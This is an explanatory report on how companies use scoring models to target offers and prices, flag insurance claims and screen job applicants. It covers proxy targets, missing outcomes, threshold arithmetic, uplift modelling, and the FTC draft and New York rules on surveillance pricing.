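# AI decisions in customer offers, insurance claims and hiring, and how companies oversee them

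## How a score becomes a decision about a person

Companies use software to help choose which offer or price a customer sees, which insurance claims get a closer look, and which job applicants go forward. An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps make, a decision about a person. The systems that matter most here are used in consequential decisions, which materially affect someone's access to, or terms for, something important such as a job, insurance or credit. Statutes differ on exactly which decisions count as consequential.

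Companies follow much the same process when they use models to decide on customer offers, insurance claims and job applications, though the three have little in common commercially. A shopper may see a pair of shoes at full price in a retailer's app, without the voucher that another customer received that morning. An insurer may hold a driver's claim for a damaged door for investigation instead of paying it. An applicant may send in a CV and hear nothing. All three people may be unaware that a model was involved.

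### From data to action

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the process with a bank loan. The bank collects the transaction records of past customers, including both those who repaid and those who did not. A learning algorithm finds the patterns associated with repayment and produces a model that estimates a new applicant's probability of repayment from their transactions. The bank then lends or refuses based on that probability and its business objectives. Other industries use the same process with different data and objectives. The paper's examples include personalised pricing, the scoring of job applicants, and propensity scoring, which estimates how likely a customer is to do something such as buy.

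In the driver's case, the data might be the policy, the details of the accident and the driver's earlier claims. The target, the outcome that developers train the model to predict, might be whether investigators found fraud in similar past claims. The model gives the new claim a score, say 0.14. The insurer acts on scores that reach a threshold of 0.10, so it sends the file to an investigator. The investigator's conclusion goes into the insurer's records, which developers use to train next year's model. For the shopper, the target might be a purchase and the action a voucher. For the applicant, there may be no fixed threshold, and a recruiter may instead start at the top of a list ranked by score.

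An accurate score does not guarantee a good outcome. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should measure the prediction, the decision and the outcome separately. They cite two American systems for identifying students at risk. A data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while an observational study suggested that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout had little or no effect.

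### What the model is trained to predict

Companies often lack data on the thing they care about, so developers use a proxy, a data item that stands in for another. A proxy can be an input, as when a postcode partly reveals race, or a target. Proxy targets are easier to overlook because they are part of the task's definition.

Employers want to hire people who will do good work, but good work is hard to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) points out that evaluations often use past hiring decisions instead. A model based on those decisions predicts whom the company's recruiters used to favor. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down applications from women's colleges. St George's Medical School abandoned an admissions algorithm that had learned from earlier decisions to screen out women and racial minorities.

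Fraud poses a similar problem because it requires intent, which a claims database does not record. Coston gives the example of the UK Department for Work and Pensions, whose model targeted inaccuracies in benefit claims. That target does not distinguish people who misread the form from people who lied on it. Investigations later found that the model's errors fell unevenly across groups, including by age and disability. A private insurer that trains a model on whether it opened an investigation makes a similar substitution, and arguably a worse one, because that target records only the company's own suspicion.

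A proxy can seem sensible and still go wrong. Caetano and colleagues describe an American algorithm that chose patients for a special care programme. Its designers used past healthcare costs to stand for healthcare need. Sicker people do tend to cost more, but Black patients had poorer access to care, so at any given level of cost they were on average sicker than white patients, and the algorithm passed them over more often. The company replied that it had never meant the cost model to be the only basis for selection.

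Ordinary testing may not catch any of this. Evaluators usually check a model against the same target its developers trained it to predict, so a model trained on past hiring decisions can score very well just by reproducing them. Coston proposes also comparing how well the model predicts a legitimate outcome with how well it predicts something it should not, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed this check for gender but not for race. Failing is a reason to reconsider the design of the task, but it does not prove that the model was predicting race.

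### The outcomes nobody sees

Even for a well-chosen target, the data are incomplete because companies observe outcomes only for some people. An employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, or a lender whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An employer that wrongly rejected a whole type of candidate for ten years would find no evidence of the mistake in its own records.

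*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial solution to the lack of performance data on rejected candidates, which is to use disagreement between decision-makers. If several recruiters apply different standards, a candidate whom one would reject may have been hired by another, and that candidate's later performance supplies some of the missing data. The method needs several decision-makers, so a company that replaces twenty recruiters with one model also loses the disagreement that would have let it check the model.

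*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines fraud-detection systems where the company never verifies the cases it flags. Frauds that the model misses eventually come to light, but flagged cases stay on file as fraud. Developers then train the next model on both, so an honest customer who was wrongly flagged is labelled a fraudster in the new training data. In an experiment built to mimic such a system, false-alarm rates initially differed only slightly between groups, and the feedback made the unfairness worse.

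When investigators check only the flagged cases, the company doesn't learn whether the unflagged ones were judged correctly. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes this problem in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, appear only for cases that staff selected for investigation. Likewise, an insurer that pays a claim without investigating it will tend to record it as honest, even if it was fraudulent. The next model trained on those records will then flag the kinds of claims the company already investigates. The obvious fix is to investigate a small random sample of low-scoring claims, though this costs money and annoys honest customers.

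Past decisions can also distort a score by changing the outcome it is meant to predict. In the mid-1990s, as Caetano and colleagues relate, researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with a history of asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been admitting those patients at once and watching them closely, so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, it would have withdrawn the care that made the score low. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains that when a decision affects the outcome, a model of what happened under the old decisions is not a reliable guide to what will happen under new ones. The same problem arises with the shopper's voucher, since a customer who bought with a discount might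 have bought without it.

### Errors, base rates and the threshold

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but did not. A system can make many errors of both kinds. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. In hiring, a good candidate whom a tool turns away is a false positive if the tool flags people for rejection, but a false negative if it flags them for interview.

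The share of flagged people who are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is among all cases. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 2%, or 200, are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. About three-quarters of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong, mostly because honest claims are so much more common than fraudulent ones.

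So where should the threshold go? Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Holding the claim costs something only if the claimant is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Paying costs something only if the claim is fraudulent, so the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Holding is cheaper when

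(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false flag costs the firm $200 and a missed fraud costs it $1,800, the threshold is 200 / (200 + 1,800), or 0.10. Of ten claimants who score exactly 0.10, nine are honest. The firm breaks even by delaying all ten claims, because nine false flags at $200 cost as much as one missed fraud at $1,800.

The $200 covers only the firm's cost. A wrongly flagged driver may spend weeks without a car, or borrow to pay for the repair. If we value that harm at $1,800, a false positive costs $2,000 and the threshold rises to 2,000 / 3,800, or about 0.53. With the same model and data, a claim with a score of 0.30 goes to an investigator under the first calculation but gets paid under the second. Before the model runs, someone has therefore decided whose costs count, quite possibly without noticing. Caetano and colleagues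 remark that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as these systems require, which here would include putting a dollar value on the harm to the driver.

The formula is a simplification. If the $200 pays for an investigator's time, the firm also spends it on fraudulent claims, which moves the first threshold to 0.11. A more serious problem is that the formula works only if scores behave as probabilities, so that about one in ten of the claims scored 0.10 is fraudulent. Many scores do not behave this way until someone has checked them against outcomes and adjusted them, and the missing outcomes make that check harder.

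### Deciding, recommending, ranking and summarising

Some systems' outputs take effect without a person's involvement, as when a website displays a price. Others are recommendations that an employee accepts or overrides. The influence of these recommendations varies widely. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues mention, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested programmes for jobseekers, while reviewers elsewhere defer to the system.

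Ranking is often no milder than either, although it looks milder. Say 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter has time to read 20 CVs. The recruiter chooses freely among those 20, and the company can truthfully report that a person chose whom to interview, but the ranking alone determined the outcome for the other 380. The score of the twentieth applicant becomes a threshold that nobody set. It moves with the competition, so the same CV with the same score might reach the recruiter in March but not in April. The same applies to an investigation team that has room for fifty files a week.

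Software that only summarises a file can still influence the decision. NORC (2024), an American research organisation, describes how health insurers review treatment and separates administrative AI, which scans large data sets, from decision-making AI, which determines cases from fixed inputs. The distinction is useful but not strict. If a summary leaves out the one doctor's note that supported the claim, and the reviewer reads only the summary, the omission may decide the case, and there is no score to audit afterwards.

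Language models make this more pressing. An older scoring system needs a table of past cases with known outcomes, but an employer can give a language model a CV and a job description and ask for a mark out of ten without any outcome data of its own. The target is then implicit in the model's training and the wording of the request, which makes it harder to inspect. A mark of seven out of ten can't be read as a probability until someone checks how candidates who scored seven turned out. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, can also request documents, write the letter and close the file, so the decision may be spread over several small actions. Liu and colleagues hold that their analysis applies whichever kind of model produces the prediction, which seems right.

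For now, most financial firms don't use AI agents to make the final decision about a customer. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Nearly half had agents that could act within predefined rules, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. No more than 9% used agents to approve customer outcomes or expected to within a year.

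### How widely companies use these systems

AI adoption figures need careful reading because surveys count different things. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reported to fellow state insurance regulators that 92% of 93 US health insurers used AI, planned to, or were exploring it. The share actively using it was 83%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*. In earlier surveys, which defined AI more narrowly, 88% of car insurers and 70% of home insurers used it, planned to, or were exploring it.

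In the health survey, 38 insurers reported AI for detecting and referring suspicious claims on individual policies, and 29 for automatically deciding claims that did not look fraudulent. For prior authorisation, where a health insurer approves a treatment before the patient receives it, 52 reported AI for approvals and 9 for denials. These counts appear to include planned as well as live systems. In Europe, the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage.

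Survey estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% worked in organisations that used AI in recruiting. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 79% of 1,000 hiring managers told Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing tools, that their firms used AI somewhere in hiring. Much of the gap is probably because "somewhere" includes scheduling interviews. Only 35% said their firms used AI to screen or rank applications, which is closer to SHRM's figure. SHRM also found that 56% did not formally measure whether their AI investments had succeeded.

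Customer offers are the hardest of the three to count. Among the health insurers, 33 reported AI for targeted online advertising of individual policies and 30 for choosing whom to contact by mail or phone, but none had a live AI model for calculating rates. Comparable figures for retail pricing are scarce. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI of any kind, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Presumably far fewer used it to set prices for individuals, though a large retailer counts as only one business and may set prices for millions of people.

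## Choosing an offer or price for each customer

Personalised pricing means using personal data to set an individual's price or discount. A retailer that wants one shopper to pay $10 and another to pay $6 can show them different prices, or show both $10 and send the second a $4 voucher. Critics and New York's lawmakers call the practice surveillance pricing.

Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that a dynamic price changes over time but is the same for everyone, while personalised prices differ between people for the same product, even at the same moment. An umbrella's price is dynamic if it rises for everybody once it starts raining, and personalised if it rises only for people whose phones show that they are far from home. A ride-hailing app could use both methods in a single quote, so two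 passengers who compare fares can't easily tell which one explains the difference.

### Who gets the coupon

The simplest way to target an offer is with a propensity model, which estimates how likely each customer is to buy. Retailers have plenty of data for this, but a high chance of purchase is a poor reason to give someone a discount. Suppose a loyal customer buys with probability 0.90 if she gets a coupon and 0.88 if she doesn't, while an occasional customer buys with probability 0.30 with the coupon and 0.10 without. A propensity model ranks the loyal customer first, so she gets the coupon, even though it raises her probability of buying by only 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the occasional customer.

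An uplift model estimates the difference that the offer makes:

uplift = P(purchase with the offer) − P(purchase without it)

The loyal customer's uplift is 0.02 and the occasional customer's is 0.20, so a retailer using an uplift model sends the coupon to the occasional customer.

The gap is wider when measured in money. Suppose the retailer earns $10 on each sale and the coupon takes $2 off. If it sends the coupon to 1,000 loyal customers, it can expect 900 sales at $8, or $7,200. Without the coupon, it would have made 880 sales at $10, or $8,800, so it gives up $1,600 to sell 20 more items. Sending the same coupon to 1,000 occasional customers raises earnings from $1,000 to $2,400. Yet the first campaign would look far better in a report that counted only purchases, because 90% of its recipients bought something.

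Uplift is harder to estimate than propensity because the retailer can't observe the same customer both with and without the coupon. It has to send the coupon to a random half of its customers and compare similar people in the two halves. A retailer that has always sent coupons to its best customers has no similar customers without coupons to compare them with. One common method is to train one model on the customers who got the coupon and another on those who didn't, then subtract the second prediction from the first. Errors in either model affect the result. With 1,000 loyal customers in each half, the estimated uplift of 0.02 would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.014, so the retailer couldn't be confident that the coupon had any effect on them.

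Uplift models can lead companies to charge their most loyal customers full price, because a discount is mostly wasted on someone who would have bought anyway. British home and motor insurers used to raise premiums year after year for customers who seemed unlikely to switch. Since January 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority has barred them from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. The rule gives insurers less reason to sell cheap first-year policies, since they can no longer earn the discount back by charging more at renewal, so people who used to switch every year may well pay more.

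### What a customer would pay

To set the price itself, a company needs an estimate of willingness to pay, the highest price at which a given person would still buy. Nobody observes this directly. If a customer buys at $8, the company learns that the figure is at least $8, and if he leaves, it learns that the figure is probably lower, or that he was only browsing. The usual approach is to show randomly chosen prices to a large number of customers for a while and to model how the share who buy falls as the price rises, for different kinds of people. For each new customer, the company then picks the price *p* that gives the highest expected profit:

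(*p* − unit cost) × P(purchase at price *p*, given the customer's data)

Ordinary sales records are a weak substitute for testing random prices. A seaside hotel charges more and fills more rooms in August, so in its records higher prices would appear to increase bookings.

Willingness to pay often reflects a lack of alternatives rather than wealth, so a poor person in a hurry may be willing to pay a high price. Most of the hypothetical cases in the Federal Trade Commission's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) are of this kind. The commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, describes a hotel that charges more to a guest whose data suggest she is travelling to a funeral, a ride-hailing company that charges more to a user who has none of its competitors' apps on his phone, and a food delivery company that raises the price for people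 it believes can't easily leave home. None of these companies needs to know what the customer earns to set the higher price.

### When personal prices help and when they hurt

How personalized pricing affects customers depends on the single price the seller would otherwise charge. Suppose a seller has two groups of 100 customers, and each unit costs it $1. Each customer in the first group will pay up to $10 for one unit, and each in the second up to $6. At a single price of $10, only the first group buys, and the seller makes 100 × $9, or $900. At $6, everyone buys and it makes 200 × $5, or $1,000, so it charges $6. If it can tell the groups apart, it charges them $10 and $6 and makes $1,400. The extra $400 comes entirely from the first group, who each pay $4 more for the same product.

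Suppose instead that the first group values the product at $14. A single price of $14 brings in $1,300, while a price of $6 still brings in only $1,000, so the seller charges $14 and the second group doesn't buy. With personal prices of $14 and $5, the seller makes $1,700. The first group is no worse off, and the second group gains $100 in total because each customer pays $5 for a product they value at $6.

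| What the two groups would pay | Best single price | Profit | Personal prices | Profit | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $6 | $6 | $1,000 | $10 and $6 | $1,400 | First group loses $400 |
| $14 and $6 | $14 | $1,300 | $14 and $5 | $1,700 | Second group gains $100 |

In the second case, a seller with perfect information and no competitors would charge the second group $6 instead of $5, make $1,800 and leave no customer paying less than the product was worth to them. The FTC acknowledges that this is the theoretical extreme, and adds that real companies know less and usually have to compete. Even with competition, personalised pricing can hurt consumers. In a 2024 paper cited by the FTC, the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou found that when only some companies in a market can personalise prices, consumers can be worse off than when all or none can.

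In a 2023 study that the FTC cites repeatedly, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized prices with ZipRecruiter, a website that sells recruiting services to employers. ZipRecruiter first showed randomly chosen prices to new business customers. The economists used the results to build a model that set a price from what each customer had told the site about itself, then tested the model's prices in a second experiment. Personalized prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers were better off, but losses to other customers exceeded those gains in total.

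Personalisation looks better for customers here because it is compared with the best single price, which was far above the $99 a month that ZipRecruiter had been charging. A customer could pay less than that price and still pay more than before the study began. These customers were also businesses, and the split between winners and losers may not be similar for people buying groceries.

The FTC concludes from the limited research that personalised pricing probably raises profits and helps some consumers at the expense of others, and that consumers become less likely to benefit as the methods grow more sophisticated. This last conclusion fits the example above, where a better estimate lets the seller raise the price from $5 to $6. But it won't necessarily hold in every case, and Dubé and Misra treat the effect on consumers as an empirical question that depends on which data companies hold.

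### How much of it goes on

The FTC also concedes that nobody knows much about how widely businesses use personalised pricing. In the Marketplace interview, Saunders doubts that it is very widespread among mainstream retailers, though he sees it "cropping up more and more" because AI makes it easy and online shoppers see only their own screens. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports a common belief that grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies use it widely, but says the public evidence is limited.

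In July 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to order eight intermediaries, companies that supply other businesses with data and pricing tools, to explain what they do. The FTC said it wanted to learn how the trade in personal data might let sellers set prices for individual customers. According to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the initial findings covered possible harms such as discrimination against disadvantaged groups, and the risk to competition when several sellers rely on the same data and algorithms. They ended with a call for more research. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the decision to release the findings. A study of suppliers can show which tools are for sale, but it is a poor way to find out how many shoppers paid more because of them.

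The most commonly cited figure is a price difference of as much as 23% between customers in grocery delivery. The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026) reports that the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, found this difference in a major platform's pricing experiments. NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* identifies the platform as Instacart and says the shoppers were buying the same product from the same store at the same time. It also includes an estimate that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year.

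This is good evidence that people saw different prices, but it doesn't show that Instacart used personal data to decide who saw which price. An experiment that assigned prices at random would produce the same pattern. To demonstrate personalisation, an investigator would have to show that the price depended on something about the customer. One way to do this is to set up accounts that differ in only one respect and compare their prices over many purchases.

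Whether a household loses the $1,200 also depends on whether prices are random or personalised. If a platform draws a new random price for each product, a household might pay more for eggs and less for bread, and most of the difference should cancel out over a year. The household loses $1,200 only if it keeps getting the higher prices, which one would expect from personalisation but not from chance. But companies use random prices to learn what customers are willing to pay, so a random price experiment may be a first step towards personalised pricing.

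Some of the other evidence comes closer to showing a price set for each customer. Smalley describes a San Francisco reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less for customers in Phoenix and the Midwest than for customers in San Francisco. Because the reporter changed only the location, the comparison shows that location affected the price. But the location was a city, so this is evidence of a price for everyone in San Francisco rather than for one person.

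In a similar case, two accounts report that prices in Target's app depended on the shopper's location, but they disagree about where prices were lower. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which a television cost $499 in the app when the shopper was inside the store and $599 in the car park. Smalley reports lower prices in the car park, in an account of a lawsuit by several Californian district attorneys that Target paid $5 million to settle in 2022. Neither account shows that Target had estimated what any particular customer would pay.

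Smalley reports that the New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company, who said that its app charged passengers more for the same ride when their phone batteries were low, since they might have no other way home. If true, this is a clear case of personalised pricing, but outsiders can't easily check it. The non-profit Consumer Reports showed that Kroger, an American supermarket chain, tracks its shoppers and sells the data for targeted advertising. Kroger has confirmed that it uses digital price tags, but denies setting prices from personal data. Its data and its ability to change prices quickly are reasons to look harder, but they don't show that it personalises prices.

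Regulators are better placed to find out because they can demand internal records. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer detailed questions about how they use personal data to charge some customers more and pay some workers less. Lawmakers have mostly not waited for the answers. In May the New York City Council (2026) presented its bills as a way to act before such practices become widespread.

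### Making companies disclose it

Congress hasn't given the FTC the power to ban personalised pricing outright. The FTC's draft policy statement of 19 August 2026 therefore makes two arguments based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

One objection to personal prices is that they can deceive shoppers. Someone who takes a carton of milk off a shelf assumes that the next person would pay the same for it. If the price is personal and the shop doesn't tell her, it has misled her about something that matters, since she might otherwise have gone elsewhere or browsed privately. A shop can also mislead her about how it set the price, for example by letting her think that she is getting a discount for past purchases when she is paying extra because of her disposable income.

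The argument that undisclosed personalised pricing is unfair follows the test in the statute. A higher price can be a substantial injury, and customers can't reasonably avoid it if they don't know it is higher. Any benefits of personalised pricing would remain if companies disclosed it, so the FTC doesn't accept them as a justification for secrecy.

A company can therefore reduce its risk considerably by being open. Under the draft, it should state clearly that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data. Describing a price as "specially selected" would probably still mislead people. In the FTC's example of an adequate notice, the retailer tells the customer that the price reflects her estimated willingness to pay, which it worked out from her earlier purchases through the same account. Marketing departments would probably object to such a notice, and having to print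 it may deter some companies from personalising prices at all.

The FTC's draft policy statement does not cover price differences caused by supply and demand or regional costs. It also leaves out insurance and credit, where the price necessarily depends on the individual. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), interprets the disclosure duty as covering individual coupons and loyalty offers as well as prices. For now, the FTC declines to take a position on whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the company discloses everything.

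The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that the statement won't have the force of law even when final, and that the FTC would still have to prove a violation of an existing statute or rule in each case. The FTC (2026) extended the public comment period to 25 September, and the text still appears to be a draft as of early December.

Some critics of regulation see the FTC statement's weakness as a merit. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) prefers the statement to the agency's earlier move towards a binding rule, partly because the FTC now admits the limits of its authority, though it still criticizes "one-size-fits-all guidance" in its subtitle. By contrast, the Center for American Progress, in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), wants the FTC to go beyond disclosure by limiting harmful uses of personal data and giving people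 control over how companies use their information in pricing.

Since November 2025, New York State has generally required businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Shoppers can't learn from the notice whether other people are paying less. It also gives neither the basis for the price nor the types of data used, so it would probably fall short of the standard in the FTC's draft.

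Even the fuller notice leaves out what other customers are paying, which is the number a shopper would most want. Shoppers can compare prices themselves, but the FTC's examples are largely about people who can't. Someone travelling to a funeral won't shop around for long, and a housebound person may have no other restaurant to order from.

### Banning it

Several governments have instead banned the practice. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* lists bans in Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle. The laws differ in scope. Maryland's Protection from Predatory Pricing Act mainly covers groceries. According to *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (Berthiaume, 2026), Seattle prohibits large grocery retailers from using a customer's personal data to change the price of groceries and other essentials.

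New York City's bill, Introduction 891, covers all kinds of retailers, online and in shops. The council passed it on 12 November 2026 by 44 votes to 5. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), the bill defines surveillance pricing as pricing in which an algorithm, wholly or in part, uses personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of up to $1,000 for each violation. Each affected consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation, as Berthiaume explains, so a retailer that showed personal prices to 10,000 New Yorkers could in principle be fined up to $10 million. Small businesses can avoid the fine by correcting a violation promptly.

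The ban exempts certain regulated activity and "bona fide" discounts, such as the council's examples of buy-one-get-one-free deals, loyalty programmes, and reductions for veterans and students. Consumer Reports objects to two other things that the bill allows. A retailer may adjust prices for local supply and demand using a customer's location, so it could charge more for grocery delivery in a neighbourhood where people have little choice because there are few shops and public transport is poor. It may also use someone's purchase history to decide which discounts to offer. Consumer Reports gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that leaves a shopper out of a sale on nappies because she often orders baby products in the middle of the night with rush delivery, and so presumably has no time to compare prices.

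The city's ban was not yet law on 4 December, although some news reports describe it as already in place. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the bill but had not yet signed it. Under the city charter, it becomes law if he neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. The 44 votes for it are more than the council would need to override a veto, so it seems almost certain to become law.

In June the state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban surveillance pricing throughout New York. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to decide whether to sign it. Retail Insight Network reports that the act exempts loyalty programmes, coupons and subscribe-and-save deals if the company offers them uniformly to everyone who meets clearly disclosed conditions. The act does not cover regulated insurers or assessments of creditworthiness. Businesses whose dynamic prices change more than once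 in 24 hours would have to provide a notice. The state's attorney general could sue for injunctions, restitution and damages. Hochul can negotiate changes as a condition of signing, and Consumer Reports warns that a state law that overrides the city's could leave New Yorkers with less protection than the city council has just voted for.

Enforcement may be the weak point in the city too. Few customers will know they have something to complain about, because a personal price looks like any other. The city's consumer department, DCWP, asked the council to let individuals sue as well, but the official summary of the bill mentions only enforcement by the department.

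### Would a ban remove discounts?

Business groups argue that it would. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Int. 891* (2026) has the longest list of offers at risk, including "just for you" grocery savings, birthday promotions, "we miss you" offers to lapsed customers, and cheaper plans for telephone customers about to be cut off. The Partnership, whose members are large employers, adds that companies would drop even lawful offers for fear of the penalties, and that small businesses would suffer most. Kim reports that Uber makes the same point about restaurants. Its delivery service lets them target discounts using people's searches and past orders, and a spokesperson said that small restaurants without that tool would lose ground to national chains. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, also warns of a confusing patchwork of city rules.

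The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, replied to Uber that the law would not affect discounts. That is too simple, but the business case against the law is also out of date. The Partnership was criticizing the June version of the bill, which centered on data from "surveillance technology" and had narrower exceptions. The definition in the version that passed is nearly word for word the one in the state bill, which answers part of the complaint about conflicting rules. If Consumer Reports is right that retailers may still use purchase histories to set different discounts, which consumer advocates regard as a loophole, then many of the "just for you" offers on the Partnership's list should remain legal.

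Discounts for abandoned shopping carts are a harder case. The Business Council of New York State (2026) describes a shopper who looks at a winter coat but doesn't buy it, and the following week gets a message offering an extra 10% off. An algorithm has used her browsing history to offer a lower price only to her, and the Business Council sees no plausible exemption for this in the state bill. A retailer could perhaps qualify by publishing the condition, so that anyone who leaves an item in the cart for a week gets 10% off. But then every customer who could wait would learn to do so. The discount makes money only while most customers don't know how to get it, and critics dislike it largely for that reason.

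Exempting discounts also raises a more basic problem, because a seller can turn any personal price into a discount by raising the list price first. In the first worked example above, the seller could set a list price of $10 and send the second group a $4 voucher. That group would have paid $6 anyway, and the first group would now pay $4 more. In the second example, the seller could set a list price of $14 and send the second group a $9 voucher, which would let them buy something they would otherwise have gone without. An inspector cannot tell these cases apart by looking at the vouchers, because the difference depends on what the seller would have charged if everyone paid the same price.

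The state bill partly addresses this by requiring uniform, disclosed conditions. A student discount also bases the price on what people will pay, and it can raise the price for everyone else. But anyone can read the rule and see whether they qualify, and the seller can't quietly exclude the tired parent.

Some of the opposition to personalised pricing doesn't depend on its effect on prices. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, told the council that using people's personal information to set prices is unfair in itself. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that consumers used to be essentially anonymous when a seller set the price, and that they are now losing this advantage. The $100 of benefit in the second example would not satisfy someone who objects on these grounds. Someone who cares mainly about what people pay could compare list prices and discounts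 in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey before and after their bans with those in neighbouring states. If the business groups are right, discounts should shrink while list prices stay the same. If list prices also fall, at least some of those discounts weren't real savings.

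## Flagging property and motor insurance claims

A shopper who dislikes a price can often go elsewhere, but someone whose car has just been hit can't, because only her insurer owes her the money and she has already paid the premiums. She also tends to need the money soon, which matters when the insurer decides how closely to examine her claim.

### From first notice to payment

A claim starts when the policyholder reports the damage, often uploading photographs. Insurers call this the first notice of loss. Software then sorts the claim. Insurers call it "no touch" if it can go straight to payment, "low touch" if it needs a little staff time, and "high touch" if it needs close attention. A claim may be high touch because the damage is complicated or because the claim looks suspicious, and the claimant usually can't tell which.

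In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) studied Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer that settles 99.9% of claims without a fraud investigation. They built a model that scores each claim as soon as the customer registers it. The model uses 66 data items, mostly about the customer's policies, premiums and earlier claims, but also age, gender, income and wealth.

Next, an adjuster may visit to estimate the damage, or a model may estimate it from the photographs. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) includes a case study in which a language model that can read images was trained further on labelled pictures of damaged cars. The model classified damage about as well as conventional image models, and could also tell a slightly damaged side window from a shattered windscreen. But a photograph of a dented door doesn't show whether the frame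 behind it is bent, so an estimate from pictures alone can easily be too low.

The estimate can also raise suspicion by itself. Fremtind's staff were pricing parts for a damaged sports car worth about $80,000 when they noticed that its interior didn't match its registered chassis number. The car's electronics pointed to a vehicle reported stolen abroad.

A claim goes to investigators if a score or an employee's judgement makes it look suspicious enough. In another Fremtind case, a customer claimed about $90,000 for stolen goods. Investigators found that the customer had reported identical items stolen before, and a locksmith concluded that the damage to the door was fake. Most of the goods also had no receipts, and the customer wouldn't let the insurer ask friends and relatives whether they had given the items as gifts. The earlier report and the fake damage are strong evidence of fraud,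 but many honest people would also lack receipts or not want an insurer to question their friends and relatives. Fremtind rejected the claim and went to the police. When the evidence is less clear, an insurer may pay in full or offer a lower amount.

### How software picks out suspicious claims

The oldest method is a list of rules that investigators write from experience, such as flagging any theft claim in the first month of a policy. Anyone can understand why a rule flagged a claim. But rules miss schemes that investigators haven't thought of, and fraudsters can learn to avoid them, for example by waiting until the second month. Rules also flag some honest claims, such as those from people who are burgled in the first month.

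Supervised models learn from past claims that investigators labelled as fraudulent or honest. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) used data on motor claims such as the policyholder's age, how many days they took to report the accident, and whether anyone called the police. The data also included how often the insurer had previously refused to compensate the policyholder, so one wrongful refusal could make the next claim look more suspicious. Investigators formally examined fewer than 1% of claims each year and labelled fewer than half of those as fraud, so a supervised model learns from a small sample of claims that had already raised suspicion.

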